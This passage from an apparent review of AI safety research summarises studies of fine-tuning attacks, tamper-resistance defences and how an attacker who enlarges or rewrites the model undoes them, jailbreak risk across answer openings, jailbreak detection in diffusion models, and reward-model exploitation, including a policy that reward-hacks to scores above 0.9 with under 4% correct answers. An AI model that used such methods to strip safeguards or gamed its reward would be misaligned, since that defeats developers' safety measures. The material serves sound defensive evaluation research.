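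The size of the differences may be more informative than the ranking. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B. The VISAGE scores were 21.1, 28.8, 32.1 and 56.1, and the rates of harmful answers were 24.7%, 19.3%, 3.4% and 1.5%. Both measures again rank the methods in the same order, but the third model's VISAGE score is close to the second's even though it gives far fewer harmful answers. Its VISAGE score may mean that its refusals are fragile. Fine-tuning all four models again, or attacking them with jailbreaks, would show whether they are.

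The fourth method is their own, and its results on Llama 3.1 show that plain requests reveal little about a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. The model gave harmful answers to 3.0% of plain requests, but an existing jailbreak attack succeeded 63.0% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time.

The same paper reports a landscape feature that stayed constant while safety failed. Bach and colleagues measured the loss on harmful texts before and after fine-tuning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.014 on the fine-tuning task. They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. Yet ordinary fine-tuning raised this model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 24.7%. The loss here measures how well the model predicts the harmful text, and that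 can stay the same while the model stops refusing. The correlation therefore does not indicate whether the model is safe, whatever it shows about how to repair it.

### Curvature as a brake on fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it for harmful purposes. Some defences try to slow this training by raising the curvature of the loss in weight space. High curvature is therefore desirable in the loss on the attacker's training data, whereas VISAGE gives a better score when the attack success rate is flat.

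Curvature slows training because it limits the step size. For example, if the loss is ½(10,000u² + v²), where u and v are two weights, a step size above 2/10,000 makes each step overshoot in u by more than the last, and training diverges. At a step size of 1/10,000, v shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. If the curvature in u were 1, a step size of 1 would reach the minimum in a single step. When the curvature is high enough, the largest safe step is too small for the updates to have a useful effect.

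*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a defence of this kind that raises the largest curvature before release and leaves the model's outputs essentially unchanged. The researchers first tested ten earlier defences meant to stop a model from relearning harmful knowledge, and all ten failed against ordinary fine-tuning when the learning rate was varied. At its stronger settings, SpecDef made training diverge at every learning rate they tried, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point. Three training methods that take curvature into account also diverged once the setting was high enough.

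These adaptive attacks were reasonable, but they did not settle the question. Under standard assumptions about the network, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows how such defences work can undo any defence in a broad class that includes SpecDef. The attack requires enlarging the model. These defences slow training by raising the largest singular value of the model's weight matrices. Making the model k times larger reduces that value to its k-th root, so doubling the model's size would cut a value of 1,000,000 to 1,000. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish accidental misuse, which higher curvature can help prevent, from attacks by skilled and motivated people, against which it gives little security.

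*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group, examines models that appear to resist fine-tuning because their developers removed harmful information. It applies Dinh and colleagues' reparameterisation objection to training speed. Two sets of weights can compute the same function but train at different speeds. Which set is used does not affect attacks on inputs. It does affect how fast the model can be fine-tuned, but an attacker may be able to convert the model to the faster version first.

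The researchers tested two published models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text from which the developers had removed hazardous biology. The table shows the results of fine-tuning each model on questions about the removed subject, starting from either the original weights or a rewritten version that computes the same function. The researchers chose the rewriting to speed up fine-tuning of the filtered model and slow down fine-tuning of the unfiltered one.

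| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered, original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| filtered, original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before rewriting, the filtered model learns more slowly than the unfiltered one, which looks like a benefit of filtering. Rewriting removes this difference on the training questions, and it can make an unfiltered model look more resistant than a filtered one. In a much smaller language model, rewriting cut the time to recover a removed ability from 280 steps to 25, though this was a single run.

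Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once rewriting is taken into account. The results are less clear on new questions, where the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrinks from 14.7 points to 6.0. With three runs per version, the uncertainty is about as large as the remaining gap. The main conclusion does not depend on this result. Slow training from the released weights is not a certificate of resistance, because a certificate would have to hold for the version that trains fastest among those the attacker can easily reach. The researchers add that filtering may still be useful without providing such a guarantee.

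### Risk across possible openings

A jailbreak success rate measures how often sampled answers are harmful, but not how close the model came to answering differently. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, propose measuring how the risk varies with the first token of the answer. For each prompt, they take the 100 most probable first tokens and sample 100 continuations of each. Another language model then labels each continuation as harmful or not. The risk of first token v, written h(v), is the share of its continuations labelled harmful.

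They summarise these values in two ways:

- **Current exposure** is the sum of π(v)h(v), where π(v) is the probability that the model chooses opening v.
- **Safe rerouting capacity** is how much room the model has to choose a safer opening. They estimate it from the plain average of h(v) and from the share of openings with h(v) of at least 0.5, where lower values mean more room.

Suppose a model has four possible openings, one with probability 0.97 and three with probability 0.01 each. If the first opening is always safe and each of the others leads to harm 90% of the time, the exposure is 0.027 and the average risk is 0.675. If the first leads to harm 2.8% of the time and the others never do, the exposure is again 0.027 but the average risk is 0.007. Both cases have the same success rate, but a small shift in the choice of opening would be far more dangerous in the first case.

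If the measurement covers every opening, exposure equals the success rate that an evaluator would get from unlimited sampling, but it also shows how the risk is distributed across openings. Zhou and Wang measured this distribution for 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and under nine existing attacks. For plain requests whose most likely opening produced no harmful continuation in 100 samples, the second column below gives the share that had at least one other opening with high risk. The other columns use the strongest attack on each request. "After rerouting" means after Zhou and Wang made risky openings less likely, which they did as a diagnostic and not as a practical defence.

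| Model | Hidden high-risk opening | High-risk openings under attack | Exposure | Exposure after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.1% | 92.9% | 0.977 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 87.9% | 0.884 | 0.647 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 34.5% | 40.2% | 0.439 | 0.058 |

The hidden openings are common, but many may be so improbable that the model would almost never produce them. They matter most if an attacker can influence how the answer begins. The share of high-risk openings under attack predicts how much rerouting helps, as expected, since a model with few safe openings has little to switch to. However, exposure before rerouting ranks the three models in the same order, so the comparison does not show that the new measure predicts more than a success rate would.

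Zhou and Wang got a stronger result by comparing two ways of choosing among the nine attacks. For each request, they picked the attack with the highest exposure either before or after rerouting. On Gemma 3, the attacks chosen by their exposure before rerouting had an exposure of 0.57 after it, while those chosen by their exposure after rerouting had 0.87. An evaluator who picked attacks by their ordinary success rate would have greatly overestimated the benefit of rerouting. This agrees with the case for adaptive attacks in image classification, and here the landscape measure helped find the better attack.

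Attacks can also change which openings are likely. When an attack on Gemma 4 led to a high-risk top opening, that opening was not among the 100 most likely for the plain request in 75.6% of cases. A fixed list of forbidden openings drawn from plain requests would miss these.

The method needs up to 10,000 answers per prompt, or 30 million in total for the three models and ten versions of each request. A single judge, Qwen 3.8 27B, assigns all the labels, and it is also the tested model that appears safest. Zhou and Wang acknowledge that they have not shown the results to be independent of the judge. Scoring a sample of the answers with a different judge would help check this with little extra compute.

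### Energy barriers in diffusion language models

Most language models write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so researchers can follow its predictions for the whole answer from the start. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, use these predictions to define a safety energy gap:

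ΔE = log(probability that the final answer is safe / probability that it is harmful).

A positive gap means a safe answer is more likely. The energy barrier is the lowest value of the gap during normal generation. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the barrier formula for paths between two models.

Computing ΔE exactly would require adding up the probabilities of too many answers. Instead, Bach and colleagues divide the total probability of words typical of refusals by that of words typical of compliance at each blank, then add up the natural logarithms of these ratios. For example, if refusal words have a total probability of 0.30 at one blank and compliance words 0.03, that blank contributes ln 10, or about 2.3.

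The ratio of these probabilities separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones before the model fills in any blanks. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.86 to 0.90 for three models (0.5 is guessing). On attacks that disguise the request, the AUROC was only 0.15 to 0.49, so disguised requests often looked safer than harmless ones.

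The researchers therefore added two measures of how quickly the predictions change during generation. They prove that changing the gap from positive to negative requires a minimum amount of movement, which grows with the square of the gap and is larger when the change happens in fewer steps. Together, the three measures had an AUROC of at least 0.83 for every attack on the two main models. The theorem applies to the word-based estimate, so it cannot rule out a harmful answer that avoids the listed words. Rapid movement also occurs in some safe answers.

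Unlike a success rate, this diagnostic gives a warning about a single request before the answer is complete. Its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown. Bach and colleagues varied one setting at a time in two known attacks, and every version that escaped detection also failed to produce harmful content, but they left attacks designed to defeat the detector to future work. The word lists also depend on the language, and the first measure was less accurate on Chinese prompts until the researchers made new lists.

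### High-reward regions in reward models

Developers use reward models to train other models, so a reward model that gives high scores to bad answers can lead those models to behave badly. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, then tested the sequences on problems from 2025.

| Reward model | Score on 2024 problems, before | Score on 2024 problems, after | Change on 2025 problems |
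|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | +0.619 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | +0.070 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | −0.042 |

They also measured the landscape around these sequences by making small changes to them and computing the volume under the reward surface. For Skywork 1.5B, the volume around the 100 optimised tokens was 2.2 times that around random tokens. They interpret the larger volume as a sign of a wide, stable region that an attacker could exploit.

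The volume shows that the high score survives small changes to the tokens, but not that it survives a change of problem, because the researchers averaged the surface over eight of the 2024 solutions. A high score before any attack can also make the volume large. Qwen gives flawed solutions an average score of 0.658 before any attack, so the volume under its surface could be large even though the optimised tokens lowered its score and did not transfer. The test on new problems is more direct evidence of a general weakness.

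Qwen resisted the token search, but a different kind of optimisation showed that it was still an unreliable reward model. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the reward on AIME problems, rewards rose above 0.9 while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. Both families of reward model failed, Skywork by rewarding elaborate but flawed reasoning and Qwen by rewarding very short answers that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing.
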